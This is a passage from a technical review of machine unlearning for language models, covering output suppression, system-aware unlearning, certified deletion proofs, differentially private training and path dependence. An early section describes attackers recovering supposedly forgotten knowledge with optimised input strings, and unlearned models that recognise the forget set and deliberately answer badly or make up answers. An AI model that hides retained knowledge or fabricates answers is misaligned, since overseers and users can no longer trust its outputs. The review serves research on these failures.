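If nobody can say what to remove from a model, the obvious alternative is to control its output. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) consider such suppression sufficient for many commercial uses, as long as the model does not reproduce the material under expected conditions.

They also conclude that gradient ascent, which its inventors intended to remove knowledge, mostly suppresses it. In one study they review, attackers recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge by adding optimised strings to the questions. Such recoveries may overstate what the model retained, because an attack that manipulates the inputs freely enough can extract text the model never learned. A comparison of how a model represents different questions internally gives stronger evidence. After unlearning, questions about material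 the model had never seen remained close to questions about retained material, while questions about the forget set formed a separate cluster. A model that had never seen the forget set should have treated it like the other unseen material. The model also got worse at answering an ordinary question when the researchers put a question about the forget set next to it. Ren and colleagues infer that the model still recognises the forget set and uses it as a signal to answer badly.

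Suppression of this kind can draw attention to what it is supposed to hide. If a chatbot answers questions about 990 people out of 1,000 and refuses for the other ten, anyone can guess that those ten asked for deletion. This matters a great deal to a person who wants no trace of her data in the model, but hardly at all for bomb-making, where a refusal gives away no secret.

A standard for outputs also has to specify what the model should do instead of answering. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, propose that an unlearned model should say that it doesn't know, and do so consistently. They measure the share of questions that the model refuses and then refuses again when asked again. A model that refuses 80 of 100 questions and repeats 60 of those refusals scores 60%. None of the nine existing methods they tested met all their requirements. A model whose internal activity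 had been randomised by one of these methods made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller that left the market because of heart risks. Their own method fine-tunes a model randomised in this way to recognise what it has forgotten, and it scored almost twice as high as the second-best method.

This standard conflicts with the requirement to match a retrained model. A model that had never read about Vioxx might well invent claims about it, and the unlearned model would then have to invent them about as often to be indistinguishable. Gu and colleagues would count that as dishonest. Their requirement seems better for a medical chatbot, but it is an additional requirement on behaviour, and a model can meet it without losing anything it learned from the deleted data.

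### Protecting only against what the system stores

The usual definition compares the unlearned model with one trained on the whole retain set. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, argue that this guards against an attacker who has all the retained records and could retrain on them. They think such an attacker is unrealistic, especially if the developer has discarded most of the records. They propose to protect only against an attacker who obtains everything the system still stores.

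Write I(D, F) for the contents of the system after it has trained on D and deleted F, including the model, any saved examples and any statistics. System-aware unlearning requires that every dataset D has a subset D′, which may not depend on the later choice of F, such that for every forget set F and every set T of possible contents

P(I(D, F) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(I(D′\F, ∅) ∈ T) + δ

and the same with the two sides exchanged. The reference is a system that trained on D′\F from the beginning and never received a deletion request. Choosing D′ = D brings back the comparison with the full retain set. The definition is stricter than the usual one in covering all stored data, so a developer can't keep a secret copy of the deleted records, and looser in letting D′ be small.

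Suppose a developer draws 1,000 records at random from a million, trains on those and discards the rest. Ten people in the sample then ask for deletion, and she retrains on the other 990. Under the usual definition this fails, because retraining from scratch would draw a new sample of 1,000. Under the system-aware definition it is exact, with the original sample as D′. Deletion requests from the 999,000 people outside the sample require no work, because their records have already been discarded.

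Lu and colleagues turn this into a method for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a weighted sum of the inputs. The method goes through the training examples in order and keeps one only if the examples it has already kept contain too little information about similar inputs. It fits the classifier to the kept examples and discards the others. To delete a kept example, it subtracts that example's share from stored sums. For n examples with d features each, it keeps on the order of

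d · n^κ · log n

examples, where the developer chooses κ between 0 and 1. With a million examples, ten features and κ = 1/2, that is about 140,000, ignoring constants, so six out of seven random deletions require no computation. Lu and colleagues cite a proof that for some model classes as simple as linear classifiers, exact unlearning in the usual sense requires storing the entire dataset. In their experiments, the method was also much faster than sharded training and the Newton-step method of Sekhari and colleagues, with comparable accuracy.

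In the same example, the accuracy guarantee covers only about seven deletions of kept examples, and further factors reduce that number. Larger datasets allow more deletions. The proof also assumes that the average label is a linear function of the inputs.

A more serious problem with the privacy argument is that the deleted records can affect which other records the system keeps. Lu and colleagues try to prove that D′\F can reveal no more about the deleted records than D\F does, because it is only a part of D\F. But suppose a dataset consists of Alice's record, which is 0 or 1, and two public records, P and Q. The system keeps Alice's record and one public record, P if hers is 0 and Q if hers is 1. After she deletes her record, the system holds either P or Q, and anyone who sees which one knows what hers was. The full retain set contains both P and Q whatever her record was, so it reveals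 nothing about it. This system satisfies the definition exactly, since one trained from the start on only the remaining public record would hold the same record.

The argument holds for a random sample, because the choice of records does not depend on what they contain. It is less secure for the linear classifier, because an attacker may know that a certain public record was in the training data and find that the system did not keep it, even though no kept record resembles it. The attacker can then infer that the system once held a similar record and deleted it. Lu and colleagues reply that an attacker could never have known about a record that the system discarded.

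That reply is hard to extend to language models, since much of their training text is on the public web, where an attacker can download it. The definition is also no looser for a developer who keeps her training corpus, because the corpus is part of what the system stores. A language model normally learns something from almost every document, so there is no obvious small D′ that would produce nearly the same model. The more plausible use, which Lu and colleagues suggest, is a linear classifier trained on features from a large model, with deletions only from the classifier's own training data.

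### Which request each standard answers

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what someone is asking for. Bogen and colleagues point out that suppressing outputs may not address a person's objection that a company used her records without consent. She wants the use undone, and retraining the model without her records does that, even if the new model can still guess things about her from data that other people agreed to share. The owner of the unauthorised reasoning data has a similar complaint, and a filter would still leave the company with the benefit of that data.

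Other people care only about what the public can see. In 2019 the European Union's highest court required suppression when it decided that Google had to hide certain links from people in the EU who searched for a person's name, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. Stopping a chatbot from helping with a chemical weapon also calls for suppression, because a model retrained without a list of dangerous papers could still work out the same answers from the remaining data. In that case suppression has to withstand determined attackers, and developers who publish a model's weights cannot rely on filters, because whoever runs the model can leave the filters out.

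A developer can often retrain a model without someone's records and also filter what it says about her, but the two measures can conflict. A filter needs some record of a phone number to block it, and it must be able to recognise Spiderman to block pictures of him. If a company deletes a woman's number from its model but adds it to a list of forbidden outputs, the company still holds her data. The deletion can be exact under the usual definition, which covers only the model, but it fails under the system-aware definition because the list is part of what the system stores.

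## Whether the proofs hold for networks with billions of parameters

The (ε, δ) definition applies to models of any size, and both retraining and training with differential privacy satisfy it. The difficulty is proving that methods requiring less compute than retraining also satisfy it. The convex proof by Guo and colleagues requires a loss with one minimum, a training run that reaches it, known limits on curvature, a Hessian that the developer can invert, and noise small enough to leave the model useful. Language models do not meet the first four conditions, and without those nobody can prove that a small amount of noise is enough.

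### One minimum, and a run that reaches it

A neural network has many equally good minima. If we swap two units in the same layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! such arrangements, a number with 2,568 digits. A penalty on large weights cannot single out one of them, because swapping doesn't change the sizes of the weights. A strongly convex loss can have only one minimum, since the point halfway between two minima would have to be lower than both. This symmetry alone therefore rules out strong convexity.

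*The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) studies models that learn a series of tasks, and restores a single minimum by penalising distance from the model that existed before each new task. If the penalty outweighs the loss's strongest downward curvature, their sum is strongly convex. The proof assumes that the curvature has known limits and that the weights stay in a ball around their starting point, which theory supports for extremely wide networks. But a strong penalty limits how much the model can learn from each task.

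The second condition fails because developers usually stop training a language model when the budget runs out, before the model reaches a minimum of the loss. At such a minimum, the gradients of all the examples cancel, so the developer can work out the correction from the deleted example alone. If training stops early, the gradient on the retained data also reflects what the model has yet to learn from them. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by assuming a limit on the leftover gradient and adding a corresponding term to their error bound.

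### Curvature and the Hessian

The proofs also need an upper bound on the curvature of the loss. For the two-weight model f(x) = a·b·x, the squared loss at x = 1 with target y is (ab − y)². Its second derivative with respect to a is 2b², which has no upper bound because b can be arbitrarily large. Restricting the size of the weights gives a bound, but a very large one for deep networks. In a chain of ten weights, each at most 2 in absolute value, the second derivative with respect to the first weight can reach 2 × (2⁹)² = 524,288, and each further weight multiplies this maximum by four.

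Researchers therefore often guess the limit or estimate it by sampling. The largest value in a sample may be lower than the true maximum, so a certificate that relies on the sampled value is not fully proven.

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries and would take up about 100 exabytes at two bytes each. Inverting it would take on the order of 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Training such a model on a trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, so inverting the Hessian to avoid retraining would require millions of times more computation than retraining.

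This computational problem has a partial solution. A program can multiply the Hessian by a vector without constructing the full matrix, using only a few times the computation needed for a gradient, and a series of these products approximates the inverse. On a small network for handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues found this method 470 times faster than working with the full matrix.

More computing power does not help if the Hessian has no inverse. In the two-weight model, doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged, so at a minimum the loss is flat in that direction and the Newton step is undefined. Away from a minimum, the loss can also curve downwards. In either case, the developer has to change the formula.

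### Noise on seven billion weights

Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of 7 billion weights shifts the weight vector by a distance of about 0.01 × √(7 × 10⁹), or 840. If a typical weight has a size of 0.02, the weight vector has a length of about 1,700, so the shift is about half that length.

The damage depends on the noise's direction as well as its length, since noise in directions where the loss is flat is harmless. For small noise, the expected rise in the loss is about σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. With σ = 0.01, the loss rises by less than 0.1 only if the average curvature per weight is below about 0.0000003.

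Proving that so little noise is enough is harder. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is enough only if the unlearned model's weights are provably within 0.002 of the retrained model's, measured over all 7 billion weights together.

For a convex model, Doikov and Koloskova bound the final error by √(r² + σ²d), where r is the distance to the retrained model before adding noise, d is the number of parameters, and σ is proportional to r. With 7 billion parameters, √d is about 84,000, but reducing r by that factor takes only about 11 more Newton steps, because the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the precision. The number of parameters is therefore not a fatal obstacle as long as each step provably brings the model closer to the retrained one, but there is no such proof for a non-convex loss.

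### The damped Newton step

Zhang and colleagues adapt the Newton step to neural networks with two changes. They add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which makes the Hessian invertible if λ is large enough. They also keep the length of the weight vector below a limit C during training. The distance between the unlearned and retrained models is then at most

2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λ_min)

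where M limits how quickly the Hessian changes and λ_min is the lowest curvature before damping. Approximating the inverse Hessian adds further terms.

This bound is trivial if the loss is flat or curves downwards in some direction, because λ_min is then zero or negative and the bound is at least 2C. Two weight vectors of length at most C are never more than 2C apart, so the bound would hold even if the developer had left the model unchanged.

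The experiments support this. For a network that sorts CIFAR-10's small photographs into ten classes, with C = 20, the computed bound fell from 390 to 43.8 as the damping λ increased from 10 to 10,000. The measured distance to a retrained model was 26.5 without damping and 26.2 at λ = 10,000, where the step is so short that the model hardly moves. The Newton step evidently did not bring the weights closer to the retrained ones. After unlearning, the network classified 87.8% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 88.0% for the original network and 82.7% for a retrained one.

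With a distance bound of 43.8, guaranteeing ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about 212 to every weight. Zhang and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.001. They chose the noise to keep the model accurate and then calculated the resulting guarantee, which had ε between 100 and 5,000 and δ between 0.1 and 1. Any procedure satisfies the definition at δ = 1, and even ε = 100 rules out almost nothing.

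They also set the constants by hand, and acknowledge that this can make the calculated guarantee imprecise. For example, they set the limit on curvature to 1, although they measured a curvature of about 12 in their digit network.

Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, show that a single Newton step does worse when the deleted examples resemble each other, because the retrained model is then further from the original. The examples may resemble each other if, for instance, many people from one country ask for deletion. Guo and Cao instead take several short steps, each within a radius where the quadratic approximation behind the step seems reliable. If the loss does not fall roughly as predicted, they reject the step and reduce the radius.

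On CIFAR-10 with biased deletions, the single damped step scored 69.2%, against 78.4% for retraining. The repeated steps came clearly closer, scoring 73.6% against 76.8% for their own retrained model. But the distance bound still assumes strong convexity, though only over the smaller region the steps pass through, where the damped loss must curve upwards at no less than a fixed rate.

### Rewinding to a checkpoint

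Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, avoid the Hessian altogether. If the original training had T steps, the developer goes back to the checkpoint from K steps before the end, trains for K steps on the retained data, and adds noise. The checkpoint still contains the influence of the deleted data on the first T − K steps, and the noise has to hide whatever that influence has become by the end:

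σ = 2mG · h(K) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (Lnε)

h(K) = [(1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1] · (1 + ηL)^K

Here m is the number of examples deleted out of n, G and L are upper bounds on the gradient length and the curvature, and η is the step size.

The formula contains powers because each gradient step on a non-convex loss can multiply the distance between two models by up to 1 + ηL. *Descent-to-Delete* assumes strong convexity, so every step brings the models closer together.

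With ηL = 0.01 and few deletions, rewinding to the midpoint of a 1,000-step run gives h ≈ 20,800, while rewinding to the midpoint of a 10,000-step run gives about 10⁴³. Rewinding further hardly helps, since h is still about 10⁴¹ even if the developer repeats all but the first of the 10,000 steps. It reaches zero only when K = T, which is full retraining.

In practice, two models may diverge far more slowly than this, but the certificate must cover the worst case. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026), which adjusts the noise to the example being deleted, faces the same difficulty. Its analysis of ordinary training without noise covers only "contractive" training, in which each step brings two models closer together. It identifies non-linear training dynamics as the main obstacle for deep models.

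Mu and Klabjan tested rewinding on ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, trained to label photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female. They deleted all the pictures of some of the celebrities. For their main comparison, they fixed the noise at 0.01 instead of deriving it from a chosen ε. After repeating 74% of the training, the network had an AUC of 0.953 on new pictures, compared with 0.984 for full retraining. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other.

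On the deleted pictures, the unlearned model had an AUC of 0.900, against 0.946 for the retrained model. Mu and Klabjan count a larger drop in this score as better unlearning, but under the definition the gap from retraining is a mismatch. The proof also assumes every training step uses the whole dataset, but the experiments used batches and estimated L and G from samples.

### Clipping and noisy fine-tuning

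Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, found a method that needs no assumption about the loss.

1. The developer shortens the weight vector to a maximum length C₀ if it is longer.
2. She computes a gradient on the retained data and shortens it to a maximum length C₁.
3. She takes a step of size γ in that direction and adds noise to every weight.
4. She repeats steps 2 and 3 until the noise provably hides where the model started, and then fine-tunes normally on the retained data.

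After step 1, any two starting models are at most 2C₀ apart, and the limit on gradients controls how far each later step can separate them. With the best number of steps, each one needs noise of variance

σ² = 36γC₀C₁ · ln(1/δ) / ε²

This formula does not depend on the shape of the loss, so the certificate is valid for any network. The remaining question is how well the model still performs after unlearning.

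Koloskova and colleagues tested the method at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 on a network with about 20,000 parameters, deleting a random tenth of CIFAR-10. The method took 23 passes through the data to reach 50% accuracy, compared with 30 for retraining. In a second experiment, they unlearned only from a small three-layer network on top of a ResNet-18 trained on public images. Here the method took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 34 for retraining.

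In one of the CIFAR-10 runs, the noisy steps reduced accuracy to almost zero, and it then recovered within about one pass of ordinary fine-tuning. Koloskova and colleagues take this as a sign that useful information had survived, but the settings make that doubtful. Regularisation halved the old weights at each of 30 steps, leaving them at about a billionth of their original size. The noise added in a single step had a norm of about 35, while clipping limited the norm of the whole model's weights to 20. The network may instead have recovered from a good set of random starting weights.

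*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) gives a general reason to expect this. The certificate covers every possible starting model, including one with random weights. Suppose the procedure fails to produce an accurate model 1% of the time when it starts from the trained model. At ε = 1 and a tiny δ, it then fails at most about 2.7% of the time when it starts from random weights. If it needed far fewer steps than retraining, it would therefore be a much faster way to train from scratch, which contradicts the assumption that retraining takes longer. So a procedure whose certificate ignores how the starting model was trained can't be both highly accurate and much faster than retraining.

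The method was also tested on ViT-Tiny, a network with five to six million parameters. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover after 300 further fine-tuning steps.

They largely prevented the collapse by adding noise to one block of weights at a time, which disturbs the network less at each step, and by replacing the worst-case distance 2C₀ with a limit on the distance between the trained model and a retrained one. But they estimate that distance by experiment, so the certificate holds only if the estimate is right.

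| Method | Largest network unlearned in full | ε and δ | Test score (retrained model) | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped Newton step, Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18, about 11 million parameters | 100 to 5,000 and 0.1 to 1 | 92.9% (93.3%) | Less than a tenth of the retraining time |
| Rewinding, Mu and Klabjan | ResNet-18, about 11 million parameters | Noise fixed at 0.01 instead | AUC 0.953 (0.984) | 74% of the training steps |
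| Noisy fine-tuning, Koloskova and colleagues | About 20,000 parameters | 1 and 0.00001 | 50% (50%) | 23 passes instead of 30 |

The largest of these networks is about 600 times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter language model, and its certificates depend on guessed or sampled constants. The only method in the table with a small ε and no such constants worked on a network about 350,000 times smaller than the language model.

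### Language models with differential privacy

The other route is to train the language model with differential privacy from the beginning. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with a billion parameters that a team at Google trained this way. The team called it the largest openly released language model with differential privacy throughout its training. It still appears to be the largest language model with a certificate of any kind, and a study from September 2026 used it as its example of a private model.

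At each training step, the developers compute a separate gradient for every piece of text, scale down any gradient longer than a set maximum, add the gradients together, and add noise to the total. This means no single piece of text can change a step by more than that maximum, whatever the shape of the loss. Because every step is private, the proof does not require comparing the model with a distant minimum.

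Very large batches keep the noise tolerable. VaultGemma used about 518,000 pieces of text per step for 100,000 steps. The noise on a billion weights is about 19,400 times the maximum length of a single gradient, but dividing by the batch size reduces it to 0.04 times that length. The same batch size and noise setting would give about 0.1 times for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.2 times for a trillion-parameter model, where the noise would be longer than any possible average gradient. A larger batch would fix this, so the obstacle is mainly the computation required and the amount of text available.

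The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. A distinguisher that wrongly flags 5% of models trained without a given piece of text can therefore correctly flag at most 37% of those trained with it. The Google team also gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It reproduced none of them, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some.

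The model is much weaker than an ordinary one of similar size:

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The Google team estimates the loss at roughly five years of progress. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of text the models generated. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43.2%, Gemma 3 51.9% and GPT-2 27.7%. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training recipe.

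### When a person's text fills many sequences

VaultGemma's guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person or one document. The developers cut long documents into several sequences, packed short ones together, and included some documents up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. A short email that appears once, within a single sequence, is protected at ε = 2. If the training data contain it seven times, the group calculation gives ε = 14, which allows the email to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 1.2 million.

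For larger amounts of text, the problem is δ, which by the same calculation passes 1 at 13 sequences, or roughly 10,000 words. A person whose writing fills that many sequences has no guarantee. A sharper calculation might extend the limit somewhat, but it would not cover a novelist whose book fills more than 100 sequences and appears several times.

Many small requests cause the same problem. If 1,000 people each ask for the deletion of one sequence, each person still has a guarantee of ε = 2 for their own text, but the company cannot claim that its model is indistinguishable from one retrained without all 1,000 sequences. This kind of training also doesn't remove what a model learned from a large unauthorised dataset, because it is designed to let the model learn patterns that many sequences share.

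To protect all of one person's text as a single unit, a developer would have to work out who wrote what on the web, and then either use much less text per person or add more noise. Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning is easier, but it leaves the pretraining data unprotected.

### What more computing power would solve

A developer with unlimited computing power could simply retrain, so in that sense every obstacle is a shortage of computing power. A 1,000-fold speedup would let private training use larger batches and lose less quality. It would also make approximate Newton steps on very large models routine, but it would not improve the certificates for those steps.

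Nobody has proved a useful limit on the distance between a large network trained with the forget set and one trained without it. For ordinary training on a non-convex loss, the limits in these proofs are either as wide as the whole space of permitted weights or grow exponentially with the number of steps. Dolgova and Stich's argument suggests that a useful certificate must account for the fact that the two networks learned from almost the same data. Nobody has shown that such a certificate is impossible, and Dolgova and Stich stress that their minimum for the noise applies to only one proof technique. For now, a developer can estimate the distance only by retraining, which is the expense that unlearning is meant to avoid.

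## Whether there is a single, obtainable retrained model to match

The (ε, δ) definition compares an unlearned model with A(D\F), the distribution of models that retraining would produce. For the largest language models, producing one such model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and usually only the developer has the necessary data. Some researchers also argue that the comparison is ill-posed when a model learns in stages, because unlearning then gives different results for models that saw the same data in a different order.

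### What one retrained model costs

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent about $490 million training Grok 4, its 2025 model. The run took about 246 million hours of processor time, which is more than 100 days on 100,000 processors, and used as much electricity as 31 average wind turbines produce in a year. These figures are uncertain because they rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. For example, Epoch AI puts the run's carbon dioxide emissions at about 154,000 tons, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts them at 72,816.

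Epoch AI found in 2024 that the hardware and energy cost of a leading model's final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, with data up to July 2026, shows that the cost of the most expensive run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

The richest developers could still afford to retrain once. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and a training run like Grok 4's would have cost about 5% of that. Retraining separately for each of 20 deletion requests would have used up the quarter's budget. A developer already planning to train a new model can leave out the deleted data at almost no extra cost, but the new model will normally differ in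 its design and its other data, so it can't serve as the retrained version of the old one.

### Missing data and records

Most people outside the company that trained a model could not retrain it at any price. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models from 2025, of which 80 were released without their training code and only four had open-source training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the dataset size or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. They may well keep these records, but a regulator cannot compare an unlearned model with a retrained one unless the company cooperates. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on patient records can repeat its own fine-tuning but not the pretraining.

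A developer, too, may be unable to retrain. Retraining requires the retained data, so a company that has discarded its training text to lower the risk of a breach cannot do it. Reproducing one particular run, rather than drawing a new model from the distribution, requires more than the data. Abdullah X notes that his replay method generally cannot give its guarantee for a model whose developer did not keep the training log and an early checkpoint.

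### One draw from a distribution

A single retrained model gives little information about the distribution of models that retraining could produce. The organisers of the 2023 competition trained 512 small image networks. Training that many large language models would cost about $250 billion if each cost as much to train as Grok 4.

This makes the definition hard to test, but not meaningless. A coin has a definite chance of landing heads even if nobody can toss it twice. But the definition requires A to be a complete description of the training procedure, including the order of the training data. A forget-only method receives the trained model and the forget set, but not that description.

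### The same data in two orders

Yu, He and colleagues (2025) ask in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* whether such a method can match retraining without knowing the order. They compare individual models instead of distributions, and count two models as equivalent if the average squared difference between their predictions on a test set is below some tolerance.

Their theorem concerns a linear regression trained in two stages, each on its own dataset. Each stage minimises

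‖Xθ − y‖² + μ · ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

where X holds the inputs, y the targets, and θ_prev the parameters from the previous stage. The second term keeps the parameters near their previous values, so the model retains something from both stages.

With one parameter, one example per stage and μ = 1, this is the toy model from the background, which moves θ halfway towards each example. Starting from 0, the sequence 2, 4 takes θ to 1 and then 2.5. The sequence 4, 2 takes θ to 2, where it stays. If someone asks to delete the 4, both models have the same target, because retraining on the 2 alone gives θ = 1.

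Gradient ascent tries to forget the 4 by increasing the loss (θ − 4)². With a step size of 0.05, each step increases the distance between θ and 4 by 10%:

| Steps of gradient ascent | Trained on 2, then 4 | Trained on 4, then 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 1.07 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 1.08 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 50 | −172 | −231 | 58.7 |

One model is close to the target after four steps and the other after seven, so no fixed number of steps is right for both. Researchers call this path dependence. The gap grows by 10% at each step, so after 50 steps it is about 117 times as wide as at the start.

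### Why the gap grows

The general proof follows the difference between the two models' parameters, Δ. Both models climb the same loss on the same k forget examples, so when we subtract one model's update from the other's, the targets cancel. What remains is

Δ after t steps = (I + M)ᵗ · Δ at the start, where M = (2η/k) · XᵀX

Here η is the step size, I is the identity matrix, and X now holds the inputs of the forget set. Multiplying by I + M stretches the part of the gap that lies in the directions of those inputs and leaves the rest unchanged.

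Yu and colleagues then show that there is almost always something to stretch. If the data come from continuous distributions, the starting gap has a part in the forget set's directions with probability 1. A test set of at least k random examples will also detect it. After some initial number of steps, the average squared difference in predictions is therefore at least a constant times

(1 + ρ)²ᵗ

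where ρ is an average growth rate that depends on the forget set and the starting gap. Two models whose predictions are far enough apart cannot both be close to the same retrained model, just as two towns 10 kilometres apart cannot both be within 4 kilometres of a third.

The exponential growth is weaker evidence for path dependence than it looks, because gradient ascent on a squared loss never converges. The −172 in the table would be a terrible result even without the other model for comparison. The theorem also does not require the model to have been trained on the forget set. The early steps are better evidence, because they show that the right stopping point depends on the model's training history, which the method has no access to.

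In a model with many parameters, gradient ascent may have no right stopping point. On this loss, it moves the parameters only in the directions of the forget set's inputs. If another training stage followed the forget set, that stage will usually have carried some of the forget set's influence into other directions, which gradient ascent cannot reach. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey, similarly argues that gradient ascent on the forget set does not reverse a language model's training, because training is path-dependent.

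### Sixty unlearned language models

People who use gradient ascent on language models stop after a few steps, since long runs ruin the model. Yu and colleagues therefore tested whether order matters that early. They took three Llama models with about 1, 8 and 13 billion parameters and two Qwen models with 1.5 and 14 billion, and fine-tuned each on four datasets:

- about 4,000 general instructions with answers
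- 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors
- 8,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions
- 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests

They trained four versions of each model on the same four datasets, placing the refusals first, second, third or last and keeping the other three in the same order. Then they unlearned the refusals from each version. They chose refusals because safety training is a realistic stage of training, not because a developer would want to remove it.

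They used three forget-only methods. Besides gradient ascent, they tried negative preference optimisation (NPO), which pushes less hard on a response once it is much less likely than before unlearning began. The third method, SimNPO, does the same without comparing the response's probability with its starting value. The table gives some of the results for one pass of gradient ascent through the refusals:

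| Position of the refusals in training | Drop in log probability of refusing, Llama 8B | Change in mathematics accuracy, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | +5.9 points |
| Second | 7.2 | −7.5 points |
| Third | 8.2 | −22.5 points |
| Last | 2.9 | +0.7 points |

The change in mathematics accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points between training orders in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Also in 13 of the 15, the model forgot the refusals most slowly when it had learned them last. When the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned them last, the refusal phrases became more likely on average under gradient ascent.

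Order also affected which method seemed best. On the same Qwen model, SimNPO reduced refusals more than gradient ascent when the refusals had come first in training (0.24 against 0.12), but less when they had come third (1.97 against 2.70). Princeton Language and Intelligence, the research group behind the work, concludes in a web summary that comparisons of unlearning algorithms are unfair unless they account for the models' training order.

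In a smaller experiment on how deeply a model forgets, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model three responses to each of 40 unsafe requests: a refusal and two differently worded ways of complying. They taught the responses in all six possible orders, then used gradient ascent on one of the two compliant wordings. In four orders, only that wording became less likely. In the two orders where the model had learned the targeted wording first, both compliant wordings became less likely than the refusal.

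### What the experiments leave open

The 20-point spread is weaker evidence than it seems because it measures changes in accuracy, not final accuracy. If one version starts at 20% and another at 40%, and both end at the retrained model's 45%, their changes differ by 20 points even though unlearning worked perfectly on both. The curves of log probability during unlearning are more convincing. Two versions of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model began with almost identical predictions on the forgotten and retained questions but diverged within a few steps, and the same happened with the 8-billion-parameter model.

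Yu and colleagues never measured how far any of the 60 models was from a retrained one, although they could have done so without further training. The reference for all four versions of a model is the same model fine-tuned on only the other three datasets, in their usual order. The version that learned the refusals last had been trained on just that sequence before its final stage, so its checkpoint from that point is the reference. Slow forgetting of the latest data is also less of a practical problem for this reason, since a developer who kept the checkpoint from before the last stage already has the retrained model and doesn't need an unlearning method.

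Chance may explain part of the variation. Because of the expense, Yu and colleagues repeated the runs with different random seeds only for small models. They used four seeds for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the uncertainty for each order was small during the first unlearning steps but grew steadily afterwards. They also fine-tuned only small adapters, so the experiments do not show how order affects the unlearning of pretraining data.

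### How far the impossibility reaches

Yu and colleagues call their result an "impossibility triangle". They argue that an unlearning method for a model trained in stages can have at most two of three properties: it needs no knowledge of the training history, it uses only gradients on the forget set, and it matches retraining.

They explicitly exclude methods that use retained data, methods that prepare for deletion during training, and certified methods with stronger assumptions about access to the model or data. The result therefore doesn't apply to the Newton-step methods, gradient descent on the retain set, partial retraining, or differentially private training, which needs no unlearning step. The theorem covers only gradient ascent on a linear model, and the evidence for NPO and SimNPO is purely experimental.

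The triangle suggests that a forget-only method could match retraining if it were also given the training history. In the toy model, knowing the order is sometimes enough. The sequences (0, 4) and (4, 2) both end at θ = 2, but without the 4 they end at 0 and 1. Someone with only the model and the 4 cannot tell which answer is right, but if she also knows that the 4 came last, she can work out that θ was 0 before it.

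With three examples, knowing the order is no longer enough to determine the retrained model. The sequences 0, 4, 6 and 16, 4, 2 both end at θ = 4, and in both the 4 came second. Retraining without the 4 ends at 3 for the first sequence and 5 for the second. Telling the two cases apart requires information about the retained data, which a forget-only method cannot access.

### One model, two correct answers

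Radić and colleagues study this problem in general, including for learners that are unaffected by the order of the training examples. They look for datasets that produce the same trained model but very different retrained models after the same examples are removed.

Their simplest example is a learner that places a threshold on a line and returns the lowest point with a positive label. Suppose it learns the temperature at which a machine counts as overheated. Engineers labelled readings of 60 and 65 as overheated in one dataset, and 60 and 95 in another. The learner returns 60 for both. If the owner of the 60 reading asks to have it deleted, retraining gives 65 for the first dataset and 95 for the second. A forget-only method receives the same input in both cases, a threshold of 60 and a request to delete the 60, so it must produce the same output, or the same distribution of outputs.

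Guessing at random does not help. Retraining on the first dataset always gives 65, so under the (ε, δ) definition the probability that the method returns anything else must be at most δ, whatever the value of ε. For the second dataset, the probability that it returns anything other than 95 must also be at most δ. Every output differs from 65, 95 or both, so the two probabilities add up to at least 1, and δ must be at least 0.5.

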